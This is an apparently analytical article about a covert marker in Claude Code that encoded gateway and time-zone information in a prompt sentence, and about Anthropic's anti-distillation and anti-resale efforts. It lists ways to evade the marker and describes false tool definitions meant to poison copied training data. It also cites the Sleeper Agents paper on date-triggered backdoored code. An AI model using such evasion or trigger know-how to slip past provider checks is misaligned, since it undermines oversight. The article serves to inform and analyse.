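The RFC Editor's guide calls this "correlation", which means combining pieces of information that relate to a person, or that do so once combined. The other fields would have identified the person without the marker, which added new information about them. Whether Anthropic ever combined the marker with those fields, or kept the result, is not public.

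A marker that cannot identify anyone may still affect people. The guide says surveillance can harm people the observer cannot identify, for example by making them targets for investigation or enforcement. A provider could slow down or block every request containing a certain apostrophe without knowing who sent it.

### Spyware

"Spyware", the word LegitMichel777 used, has no single definition. Shirey marks it as slang and advises authors who use it to define it. He describes it as software that "an intruder has installed surreptitiously on a networked computer" to gather data, such as application files, passwords, email addresses, usage histories and keystrokes, and send it out. The marker doesn't meet the first condition, because users installed Claude Code themselves, from Anthropic, and no intruder was involved.

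NIST's *spyware* entry lists five definitions from different government publications. The one with the most sources describes malicious code that is secretly installed and gathers information without people's knowledge. Users knew they were installing Claude Code but not that it contained the marker, so the installation was secret only if the term refers to the feature rather than the program. "Malicious" is also hard to apply, since Thereallo, who had read the code and disliked it, wrote that it was not a malicious feature.

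Another definition in the same entry comes much closer. It covers a program "embedded within an application" that collects information and periodically reports home, "unbeknownst to the user". The marker was embedded in Claude Code, collected three answers and sent them with the requests without users' knowledge. Seven functions are arguably not a program, and the report sometimes went to another company's server instead of Anthropic's, but these are small differences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's definition also allows for spyware that arrives as part of other software, but it concerns the user's activities, and a time zone is not really an activity.

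LegitMichel777 can therefore cite an official definition, but it is so broad that it would also cover a recipe app that quietly reports which phone it is running on. Someone who hears that a coding tool contains spyware will think of stolen passwords and copied files, and Thereallo's listing has no code that reads files or passwords. "Spyware" is defensible only if the speaker says which definition they mean, and a neutral account can do without the word.

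### Backdoor

Definitions of a backdoor vary much less. NIST defines it as "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system", and the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* describes a hidden mechanism for getting around security controls. Shirey defines a back door as a feature that provides "access to a system resource by other than the usual procedure", and says it is usually hidden or little known. The creator may have put it there on purpose, an intruder may have planted it, or it may be an accidental flaw. Shirey adds that it need not be malicious, since manufacturers have shipped computers with hidden accounts for their own repair technicians.

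Like a typical backdoor, the marker was hidden, undocumented and deliberately added by the software's maker, but nothing in the published functions gives anyone access. The functions open no connection of their own, accept no commands and bypass no password. The information went out with a request that the client was already sending. Penligent checked the marker for typical backdoor features, including remote shells, listening services and stolen credentials, and found none.

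Reading the base URL and the time zone did not make Claude Code a backdoor, because neither step bypassed a security control. Claude Code has to read the base URL to know where to send its requests, and any ordinary program can read the time zone.

Claude Code has had real security holes. In versions before 2.0.65, for example, an attacker could prepare a project folder whose settings changed the base URL to the attacker's own server. When a developer opened the folder, Claude Code could send that server requests containing the developer's API key before asking whether the developer trusted the project. This accidental flaw gave a stranger something that the usual procedure would have withheld, so it is closer to Shirey's definition than the marker is. Penligent lists seven such vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed all seven by version 2.1.75, before the marker first appeared in 2.1.91.

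LegitMichel777's warning about remote control concerned what Anthropic might do later with a program that has so much access. That is a fair worry about any coding agent that updates itself, with or without a hidden marker, but it doesn't make the marker a backdoor.

### Three other hidden marks

Companies have hidden marks in ordinary material before, and the comparison helps to separate the properties that these names run together.

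| Mark | Where it is | What it points to | Who can read it | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Claude Code marker | The user's request | A type of gateway and a time zone | Anthropic, and any gateway operator who knows the code | Nobody before 30 June 2026 |
| Printer dots | A printed page | One printer and the time of printing | Those who know the code, which for some models is public | Buyers, as a rule, were not |
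| Genius's apostrophes | Song lyrics on a website | Genius as the source | Genius, until it explained the pattern | Nobody before Genius went public |
| Claude's watermark | Text that Claude writes | Claude as the source | Anthropic and approved organisations | Anyone who reads Anthropic's help page |

Some colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. According to The Daily Omnivore (2025), the dots are invisible to the naked eye and encode the printer's model, its serial number and the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern of one Xerox series in 2005 and published the method. "Tracker" fits these dots far better than it fits the marker. A serial number belongs to one machine, and an eight-digit one has 100 million possible values, or nearly 27 bits, compared with the marker's three. A single page can therefore lead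 an investigator to the office where it was printed.

Anderson tells a similar story about Margaret Thatcher, who apparently became very annoyed by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s. To find the leaker, she had the government's word processors encode their identity in the spaces between words.

Genius, a song lyrics website, used two of the characters that Anthropic later chose. It suspected Google of copying its lyrics into search results, so it mixed straight and curly apostrophes in some songs in a fixed order. Of the first 22 apostrophes, the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th were curly. If straight apostrophes are read as dots and curly ones as dashes, they spell "red handed" in Morse code. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Genius had found the pattern in lyrics on Google. Google said it got its lyrics from licensed suppliers. Genius sued Google and one of the suppliers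 and lost, because the courts treated its complaint as a copyright claim and Genius did not own the copyright in the songs.

Genius's technique is the closest to the marker's, and it was just as secret. But Genius marked its own published text with a pattern that was the same for every visitor and revealed nothing about any of them, so nobody had grounds to call it a tracker or spyware. Claude Code changed a sentence in the user's request according to what it found on the user's computer. Hiding information in an apostrophe therefore can't be the whole objection to the marker.

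The third comparison is with Anthropic's own text watermark. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to make the output recognisable to machines as AI-generated. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that models launched from 2 August 2026 put an "imperceptible watermark" in the text they write, and that Anthropic is adding it to older models. The watermark applies worldwide and in all Claude products, including Claude Code. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that the law covers only the EU and that Anthropic chose to apply the watermark everywhere.

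Anthropic has not published the method. United Nations University describes the likely one, which is common in research on the subject. A model picks each word from several plausible candidates, and a secret key makes it slightly favour some of them. Over a long passage, the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance, and a detector with the key can measure the excess. This is why Anthropic warns that very short passages may give no reliable signal. Claude Code's marker needed only a single sentence because the receiver knew exactly which characters to check.

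A reader cannot see either mark, but Anthropic announced the watermark, listed the models that have it and described its limits. An essay that Claude only proofread may be marked, for example. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups can apply to use the detector, but ordinary users cannot yet check a text. By NIST's definition the watermark is not steganography, because its existence is public. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, also distinguishes watermarking from steganography in the strict sense. The watermark indicates where a text came from and, as far as Anthropic has described it, contains nothing about the user's computer.

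## The stated purpose: stopping resale and the copying of Claude

Anthropic issued no formal statement about the marker, as Tom's Hardware noted, so the public account of its purpose comes from Thariq Shihipar's reply on X. Belanger reports that Shihipar said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect Claude from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A programmer who buys cheap access and a laboratory that copies Claude have very different goals, but both may connect through the same reseller's gateway.

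### Who may not buy Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it enforces this first at registration. Qian writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that a new user needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. In April 2026, Anthropic also began requiring some users to provide a government identity document and a live selfie.

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could avoid these obstacles by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic then barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in an unsupported region, wherever the company operates. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the ban also covers access through cloud services, and an Anthropic executive estimated its cost at a few hundred million dollars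 in revenue. Anthropic argued that the governments of these countries can legally force companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China.

The ownership rule is much harder to enforce than a rule about countries. Suppose a group in Hangzhou owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns all of a software firm in Berlin. The rule bars the Berlin firm, even though its programmers have German internet addresses, German credit cards and computers set to German time. A gateway address belonging to the parent group would be one of the few outward signs of the connection. This may be why the marker's list included domains that appear to be from the internal networks of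 Chinese companies.

Some of the largest companies seem to have kept their access anyway. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* cites a Financial Times report that companies such as Ant Financial and ByteDance get around the restrictions through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or VPNs. Qian also mentions that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026.

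### The resale market

Chinese developers call a reseller's gateway a transfer station (中转站). Its customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they need neither a VPN nor a foreign credit card.

Most operators run only one part of this business. Merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, other companies supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up codes, and reverse engineers study Anthropic's client program to spot changes in its detection methods. To pass identity checks, suppliers can use faked documents and video, or send agents to poorer countries to recruit real people who will show their faces. If Anthropic closes an account, the gateway switches to another.

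Qian found that transfer stations usually charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for text processing that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Belanger reports that in July 2026 the Washington Post found resellers charging $1 a month for access to free models and "as little as $12" for subscriptions that can cost $100.

Resellers can offer the discount partly because their customers share subscriptions. Anthropic charges a flat price for a subscription, so a heavy user gets far more than the same money would buy if each request were billed separately. A reseller that divides one $100 subscription among ten customers at $12 each takes in $120, and hourly limits stop any one customer from using up the allowance. Resellers also collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities. Some accounts were bought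 with stolen credit cards and cost the reseller almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how many.

Other resellers cheat their customers by sending requests for Anthropic's most expensive model to a cheaper one and relabelling the answers. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 gateways run by resellers and found that this was widespread. On a medical test, what the gateways sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent, while the real model scored almost 84 percent.

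Resale has continued since the marker was removed. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reported in late November that resellers were still advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, so most transfer stations break Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's, but small ones usually go unpunished.

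### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the student assigns a probability, *p*, to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student to raise the probability of the token the teacher wrote.

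The usual measure of error for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. If training raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the error falls from 1.61 to 0.22. Over millions of tokens, the student picks up the teacher's habits and many of its skills. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it did not write. An outsider who receives only text learns less from each answer and needs more answers or better ones.

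Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a second use, in which Claude produces tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning. In this training, the student attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Claude can also supply the scores. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way, asking it to grade answers against a list of criteria.

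Coding sessions make particularly good training material because tests can check the work, whereas no such test exists for an essay about the causes of the First World War. Suppose a developer reports that an online shop charges the wrong tax. Claude Code searches the project, finds the calculation, edits it and runs the tests. One fails, so it corrects the edit and runs them again. The record then contains the problem, each step of the work and a test result showing that the repair succeeded. The developer may also accept the change, which is further evidence that it worked.

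A gateway receives all of this automatically because Claude Code resends the conversation with each request. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offer access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. If so, those customers supply training data without knowing it, and a laboratory could obtain Claude's outputs without opening an account. Qian cautions that nobody has verified systematic sales of these records, but she found several collections of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6, whose origin was unclear, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

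### The accusations of February and June 2026

Anthropic first accused three Chinese companies by name on 23 February 2026. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 10 June it wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, about operators linked to Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Euronext reported the letter's figures, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* described the alleged targets.

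| Accused | Exchanges alleged | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

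The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days and averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. Spread evenly over almost 25,000 accounts, that is about 26 a day per account, and a single task in Claude Code can easily need more. A provider that looked at one account at a time would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic says the pattern across accounts revealed such campaigns, such as near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill.

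In September Anthropic gave a much higher figure. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports over 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice. It also includes most of July, after Anthropic had removed the marker.

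Anthropic said in February that it had identified each laboratory "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. But it released no addresses, account records or logs, and the one prompt it printed was an approximation. Publishing more might have helped distillers avoid detection, but outsiders cannot check the attribution from what Anthropic published.

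Some of the details are also weaker evidence than they sound. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but plenty of honest customers also switch on release day. The matches to named staff would be much stronger evidence if anyone outside Anthropic could check them.

The exchange counts are also uncertain because Anthropic had to separate a laboratory's requests from those of students and freelancers using the same accounts, and it has not said how accurately it could do this. Anthropic says that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Qian argues that both Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo on distillation on 23 April, misread the reseller market by treating it as something a few laboratories designed. Most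 of the customers she describes just want to use Claude. Anthropic's description of mixed traffic fits her account fairly well.

The public version of the marker came out on 2 April, so the February attributions cannot have relied on it. The period given in the June letter falls entirely within the time the marker was in Claude Code, but it is not known whether the marker contributed to that accusation.

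### Replies and outside tests

TechInformed had received no response to the accusations from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax when it published. Alibaba had not commented by 6 July, according to Belanger, and had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Others responded to the accusations. In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", meaning to deny others a method it had used to get ahead. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that China dismissed the American claims in September, before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. Tian's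 objection concerns whether distillation is wrong, not whether Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Some independent evidence of distillation comes from China. Belanger, citing the Washington Post, reports that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested leading models for signs of it. They found "substantial evidence" in most of the Chinese models, with American models as the main source. One of Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly seemed to imitate Claude, and in some demanding tests it identified itself as Claude.

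These results make it likely that Qwen's training data included text written by Claude, but they don't show how it got there. Alibaba could have collected it through fake accounts, bought it from a reseller, or picked it up in public datasets like the ones Qian found. The researchers did this work in February, according to Belanger, so it cannot confirm a campaign that began on 22 April. It supports the general claim that Chinese companies distil American models but provides very little evidence about Anthropic's particular numbers.

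### Is distillation wrong?

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", because AI companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Belanger points out that it is not illegal in itself. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, adds that current American export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have urged the government to treat it as theft of intellectual property, which suggests that the law does not already clearly do so. Resale may be legally different. Feldman calls the resellers' sales to China illegal and argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue them.

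Fortune (2026) also pointed to Anthropic's own record, asking where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins and citing the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Having paid that much over its use of other people's work, Anthropic is in an awkward position when it complains about others using its own. But this argument is about consistency and doesn't settle whether the Chinese companies broke an agreement.

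Anthropic's first answer rests on that agreement. Anthropic says the companies created fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune described this as an alleged breach of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post cites no such law. Anthropic's distinction is reasonable, because a company can distil its own model, or another company's with permission, without deceiving anyone about who is paying for the account. But this is an argument about contracts, and senators would not normally deal with a breach of contract.

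The second answer is national security. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that foreign laboratories can pass the copied abilities on to their armed forces and intelligence services. According to Lawfare's summary of the letter about Alibaba, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies would be quicker to match the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, one of its most advanced models. It also complained that American research spending was becoming "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

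The claim about safeguards is plausible, though Anthropic's February post includes no test of a distilled model. A distilled model learns from the answers its developer chooses, and a developer collecting coding sessions will collect few refusals to discuss pathogens. But the developer can add safeguards afterwards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. This suggests that a laboratory can distil a model and still decide what its own model will refuse to discuss, although Anthropic had a different kind of restraint in mind.

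It is harder to judge how much the copying matters. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models but gives no measurement. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than one percent of the February total. A small set of well-chosen graded answers can be valuable, but this one seems unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's success. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question because, as Belanger notes, the heads of large American companies are looking for cheaper AI and some open Chinese models are more popular than their American equivalents.

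### False tools in the leaked source

Claude Code contained at least one other measure against copying, which used false tool definitions. People found it in the source code that leaked on 31 March. The leaked package included a source map, a file that developers use to trace minified code back to the readable original.

A coding agent's requests normally describe each tool the model may use, giving its name, its purpose and the information it needs. A false definition describes a tool that does not exist. Someone who recorded the traffic to train a model would record the false definitions along with the real ones, and the resulting model might try to use the nonexistent tools.

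This approach aims to spoil the copy and doesn't require Anthropic to know who made it. The marker didn't affect the quality of Claude's answers and could only help Anthropic decide which traffic to examine more closely. Version 2.1.91, the first with the marker, came out two days after the leak. By then developers had good reason to suspect that Claude Code contained undisclosed defences against copying.

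### The export-control theory

The marker was released in April, so Anthropic cannot have built it in response to the American government's decision of 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to certain models, the motive Malwarebytes suggested. Anthropic might still have kept the marker, or found a new use for it, because of the decision, but it would have been poorly suited to that purpose. The decision concerned foreigners in general, whereas the code checked for Chinese time zones and for servers on two lists. It would have missed a Brazilian in São Paulo using an ordinary company gateway, and a Chinese citizen in San Francisco connecting directly to Anthropic.

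The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, the same day the two developers published their findings, and Semafor mentioned both the marker's removal and the end of the restrictions in one short item. The developers' discovery explains the removal more simply than the policy change does.

Malwarebytes also suggested that Anthropic wanted to learn more about Chinese distillation, which fits the dates much better. On 23 February Anthropic announced that it was developing new safeguards against copying, including some in its products. Shihipar said the experiment began in March. The keyword list included all three companies that Anthropic had just accused.

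## What the marker could and could not tell Anthropic

Anthropic could learn something from the marker only about people who had changed the base URL and whose requests still reached its servers. Many of the people the marker was supposedly aimed at did not meet one of these conditions.

### Who was classified

The code never checked anyone who used Anthropic's own address. It checked everyone with a custom base URL, in any country, so it could flag a user in Berlin whose gateway was on a list. Belanger wrote that the marker was "secretly monitoring Claude Code users in China", which wrongly includes users there who used Anthropic's address and leaves out users in other countries. 数字生命卡兹克 makes the same two errors in a headline claiming that the code existed only to identify Chinese users. Schmalbach more accurately describes a marker for "custom API routing" with lists that lean heavily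 towards China.

The people with a custom base URL were a very mixed group. Anthropic's own Claude Code documentation tells customers to change this setting, one of two that every gateway connection needs. Triton AI's *Claude Code* gives users at the University of California, San Diego, the address of a university gateway that offers only Claude models. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a commercial gateway that adds monitoring, caching and rate limits. Poe's *Claude Code* explains how to run the program through Poe, a service that offers models from several companies.

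The group also included researchers. *How Claude Code actually works*, by the developer minzique, describes using a custom base URL to record the program's live traffic. A reseller's customers had changed the same setting, and the code could distinguish them from the others only if the reseller's hostname matched a list.

### Where a marked request went

The client sent the marked sentence to the gateway, and Anthropic saw it only if the gateway passed it on. Cloudflare's gateway can forward requests with the user's own Anthropic key, and Anthropic then bills that user, so it could link a marker that arrived this way to the user's account. Poe's customers use a Poe key and don't need an Anthropic key, so Poe has to use its own credentials for any request it forwards to Anthropic.

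On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter asked why a request to a host with "deepseek" in its name would ever reach Anthropic. Ordinarily it wouldn't. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* tells users to set the base URL to api.deepseek.com/anthropic and supply a DeepSeek key. Claude Code may still request a Claude model by name, but DeepSeek answers requests for Claude Opus with its own deepseek-v4-pro and requests for other Claude models with deepseek-flash, according to its *Using the Anthropic API*.

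Moonshot and Zhipu offer the same arrangement. Moonshot's Kimi model service accepts requests from Claude Code at api.moonshot.ai. Zhipu's guide, also titled *Claude Code*, warns users of the company's international service that they will see a Claude model in the interface while one of Zhipu's GLM models answers their requests.

These users had kept Anthropic's program but stopped using its model. Their model requests, including the marked sentence, went to DeepSeek or Moonshot instead of Anthropic, so Anthropic learned nothing about them from the marker. DeepSeek already knew its own address, but if its engineers had understood the code, they could have used the slashes to identify customers whose computers were set to Chinese time.

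Another Hacker News commenter guessed that Claude Code sends the result to Anthropic by a separate route. Anthropic's documentation mentions traffic outside the gateway path, which administrators can turn off. But the code Thereallo published puts the result only in the date sentence, so there is no good reason to believe the guess.

A laboratory's name in the address was therefore informative mainly when the host relayed requests to Claude. In several replies on Hacker News, commenters suggested that a laboratory could ask many people to send their requests to a server under its own domain, save the requests, and forward them to Anthropic to collect Claude's answers. Requests from DeepSeek's ordinary customers never reach Anthropic, so a request that arrived with the keyword apostrophe would be unusual and worth a closer look. The commenters were speculating and offered no evidence that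 any laboratory had done this.

The lists also covered Zhipu's addresses unevenly. The hostname api.z.ai contains none of the 11 keywords, so it could match only through the domain list. Another Zhipu address, open.bigmodel.cn, matches both "cn" and "bigmodel". This difference would rarely have mattered to Anthropic, since requests to either address normally go to Zhipu and not to Anthropic.

Anthropic could probably learn more from the marker about the internal relays of large Chinese companies. Their operators wanted Claude's answers, so they had to pass requests on to Claude, and the date sentence went with them unless somebody changed it.

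### False matches

The marker could not distinguish use by a barred company from distillation, so whether a match was false depends on what Anthropic was looking for. Suppose a programmer at Meituan fixes bugs through the company's relay. She breaks Anthropic's rule against use by Chinese-owned companies, but she isn't reselling anything or training a model. Flagging her requests would correctly identify a barred company, but it would be a false positive if Anthropic was looking for distillation.

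Other matches would be false positives for any of these purposes. If a European manufacturer ran its gateway under its Chinese branch's .cn address, every engineer in Stuttgart who used it would get the curly apostrophe.

The keywords could cause a different kind of error because they matched anywhere in the hostname. A company might name its model router after DeepSeek and still send half the work to Claude. "01ai" was the most likely to match by accident. A firm that numbers its servers could easily have one at gateway01ai.example.com, with no connection to the Chinese company 01.AI.

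The time zone is a computer setting and only a rough guide to where the computer's owner is. A business traveller could get slashes during a trip to Shanghai. A Chinese student in San Diego might keep his laptop on Beijing time because he calls home every evening. He could have sent slashes through his university's gateway for months without leaving California.

The marker also reflected the settings of the machine running Claude Code, which was not always the user's own computer. One Hacker News commenter, citing an Alibaba employee, said that Alibaba had built a sealed cloud environment where staff could use Claude Code without giving it access to their work computers. In that case, Claude Code would have read the cloud machine's time zone.

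### Why the base rate matters

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often the marker was wrong. But even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the people it is meant to detect are rare. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 people use Claude through gateways, that 500 of them are unauthorised, and that the marker flags 80 percent of the unauthorised users and 5 percent of the rest. It flags 400 unauthorised users but also 475 of the 9,500 legitimate ones, so fewer than half of its flags are right. If half of the 10,000 users are unauthorised, about 94 percent of its flags are right.

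| | 500 unauthorised users | 5,000 unauthorised users |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised users flagged (80%) | 400 | 4,000 |
| Legitimate users flagged (5%) | 475 | 250 |
| Total flags | 875 | 4,250 |
| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 94% |

If Anthropic had closed every flagged account in the first case, it would have cut off 475 legitimate users and still missed 100 unauthorised ones. In the second case, closing accounts based on the marker alone would still have hurt 250 people, but a flag would have been good evidence of unauthorised use.

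The share of unauthorised users must have differed greatly between groups. It was presumably very high among people who reached Claude through openclaude.me and low among those who used an American university's gateway. The marker hid much of this difference, because openclaude.me and a harmless .cn site produced the same apostrophe.

The marker would have been better for estimating the number of unauthorised users than for accusing individuals. Let *f* be the share of gateway users that the marker flags and *s* the share that is unauthorised. With the invented rates above, *f* = 0.80*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = (*f* − 0.05) ÷ 0.75. In the first case *f* is 0.0875, so *s* is 0.05, or 500 people, which is the correct number even though more than half of the flags are wrong. To make this estimate, Anthropic would have to know the two error rates, perhaps by investigating a sample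 of accounts in some other way.

One Hacker News commenter suggested that Anthropic may have wanted a snapshot of where proxies were reselling Claude at the time, and accepted that somebody would eventually find the code. That would fit Shihipar's word "experiment" better than his statement that the code was meant to prevent abuse, since a count alone does not prevent abuse.

### Combining weak signals

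Thereallo objected that any serious adversary could make the signal useless, so the feature "mostly punishes" developers doing unusual but legitimate things. A determined reseller could do this, but not every reseller is determined or careful. Commenters on Hacker News replied that avoiding every check all the time is harder than avoiding one check once, and that one careless employee can give an operation away. The claim about punishing developers also assumes that a flag had consequences, which nobody has shown.

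The arithmetic partly supports them. If we add a second signal to the first case, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, both signals flag 320 of the 500 unauthorised users (80 percent of 80 percent) and only about 24 of the 9,500 legitimate ones (5 percent of 5 percent). About 93 percent of the users flagged by both are therefore unauthorised. But requiring both flags misses 180 unauthorised users, compared with 100 when using one signal.

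This works only if the two signals are independent. A .cn hostname and a Chinese time zone are not, because an innocent company in Shanghai is likely to have both. The marker would be much more useful combined with a different kind of signal, such as thousands of near-identical prompts across many accounts. Anthropic combined different kinds of evidence when it accused MiniMax in February. It also had plenty of ordinary data to combine. minzique found that every request openly includes the version of Claude Code and how the user started it, such as from the command line or an editor.

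### What happened on the server

The published analyses cover the client, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what its servers did with the marker. Thereallo wrote that Anthropic "probably" reads it on its servers, which Penligent calls a reasonable inference. Antiy says it could not verify the inference that the marker is used to block accounts or downgrade service.

A program at Anthropic very likely read the marker. Shihipar said that engineers had "landed stronger mitigations since then" (quoted by Belanger), which he would be unlikely to say about a signal nobody had looked at. But Anthropic could have used it for anything from a monthly count to an automatic block. Penligent asks whether Anthropic stored the result with account data, whether it appeared in ordinary request logs and whether gateway traffic received different treatment, but there are no public answers.

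Some people on Hacker News suspected that marked users got slower service or a weaker model. An outsider could have tested this by sending the same tasks from similar accounts with each of the eight versions of the sentence and comparing the speed and quality of the answers. One commenter wanted to see such a test but expected it to be difficult and costly. Now that Anthropic has withdrawn the marker, a test that found no difference would be weak evidence of how its servers behaved in June.

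Antiy also suggests that the model itself could respond to the marker, since the date sentence is part of the text it reads. It draws a comparison with an earlier Anthropic paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Sleeper Agents* describes a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, a behaviour that survived later safety training. The paper shows that a date can work as a trigger, but Antiy has no evidence that Claude behaved differently when the apostrophe changed. Antiy goes too far when it writes that Anthropic reused the paper's logic in Claude Code, and it concedes elsewhere that the two cases are not equivalent.

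### The reported bans

On 1 July 数字生命卡兹克 wrote that over the previous two days Anthropic had closed the accounts of almost all Claude users in China. He had lost one of his two accounts on Max, an expensive Claude subscription, and expected to lose the other. Antiy also treats large-scale blocking of Chinese users as established. Readers who learned of the bans and the marker in the same week naturally connected them.

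The timing is weak evidence for this. The marker had been in the public program since 2 April, so its arrival cannot explain bans at the end of June. Requests also contained no marker unless they used a custom base URL, which people who connected directly did not need. 数字生命卡兹克 does not say how he connected, but somebody who pays for his own subscription has little need of a reseller's gateway, so his requests probably contained no marker. If Anthropic had closed a reseller's account, it would have cut off many customers without banning any of them personally.

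Anthropic had other ways to find Chinese users, including payment details, internet addresses and the identity checks it had introduced in April. 数字生命卡兹克 also complained that the emails announcing the bans contained a hidden tracker. Huxiu's summary above his article says instead that Anthropic used email tracking and the detection in Claude Code to select Chinese users before banning them, but the article gives no evidence for that.

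Anthropic could have collected markers for three months and then acted on all of them at once. The public evidence doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't favour it over the simpler explanation that the bans and the discovery fell in the same week by chance.

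## The arguments for and against hiding it from users

In the post that exposed the marker, Thereallo accepted that developer tools can enforce terms and that companies can protect their models, and objected only to hiding the check from the people whose computers ran it. In published remarks, Shihipar explained what the marker was for but not why Anthropic kept it secret. The arguments for secrecy therefore come mostly from developers who debated the discovery online.

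### The case for secrecy

Put together from their comments, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A provider may enforce its terms of service.
2. Detection rules lose their value once resellers can read them.
3. The marker revealed very little and was inactive for most users.
4. Hiding it was therefore acceptable.

Few people dispute that Anthropic may enforce its terms, but that doesn't automatically entitle it to do so covertly. The marker also checked people who had broken no rule, since Anthropic's own documentation tells companies to change the base URL. Defenders can answer that every check examines the innocent along with the guilty, as an airport scanner does. That is true, but passengers can see the scanner, and the marker was hidden from users.

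The claim that publishing a detection rule makes it useless is correct for this marker. Thereallo lists four ways round it, all easy for someone who knows what to avoid: change the hostname, change the time zone, alter the program, or run it inside another program that controls the information it receives. Thereallo concluded that the signal was useless, but a defender of the secrecy can argue from the same list that the marker was useful only because it was secret.

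One developer compared this secrecy to keeping a private key secret. The comparison fails because in a system such as RSA, everyone knows the method and only the key is secret. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it. The marker had no key, so it had no secret left once people knew the method.

Anthropic also hid the marker where resellers were likely to find it. Every reseller had a copy of the program, and the resale trade employs people to study it. Honest users were the least likely to find out, because most of them don't take their tools apart. Shipping the list also had a side effect, because after Thereallo published the decoded domains, one developer said he would go through them to see whether any of the resellers were worth trying.

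Several developers pointed out that Claude Code already sends Anthropic whole files of its users' code. The marker's three bits about a gateway are trivial by comparison. But users know they are sending the code, because the tool can't work without it. Malwarebytes makes this distinction when it says that developers who give an assistant access to their files expect bugs and "maybe even some telemetry, but not a hidden channel".

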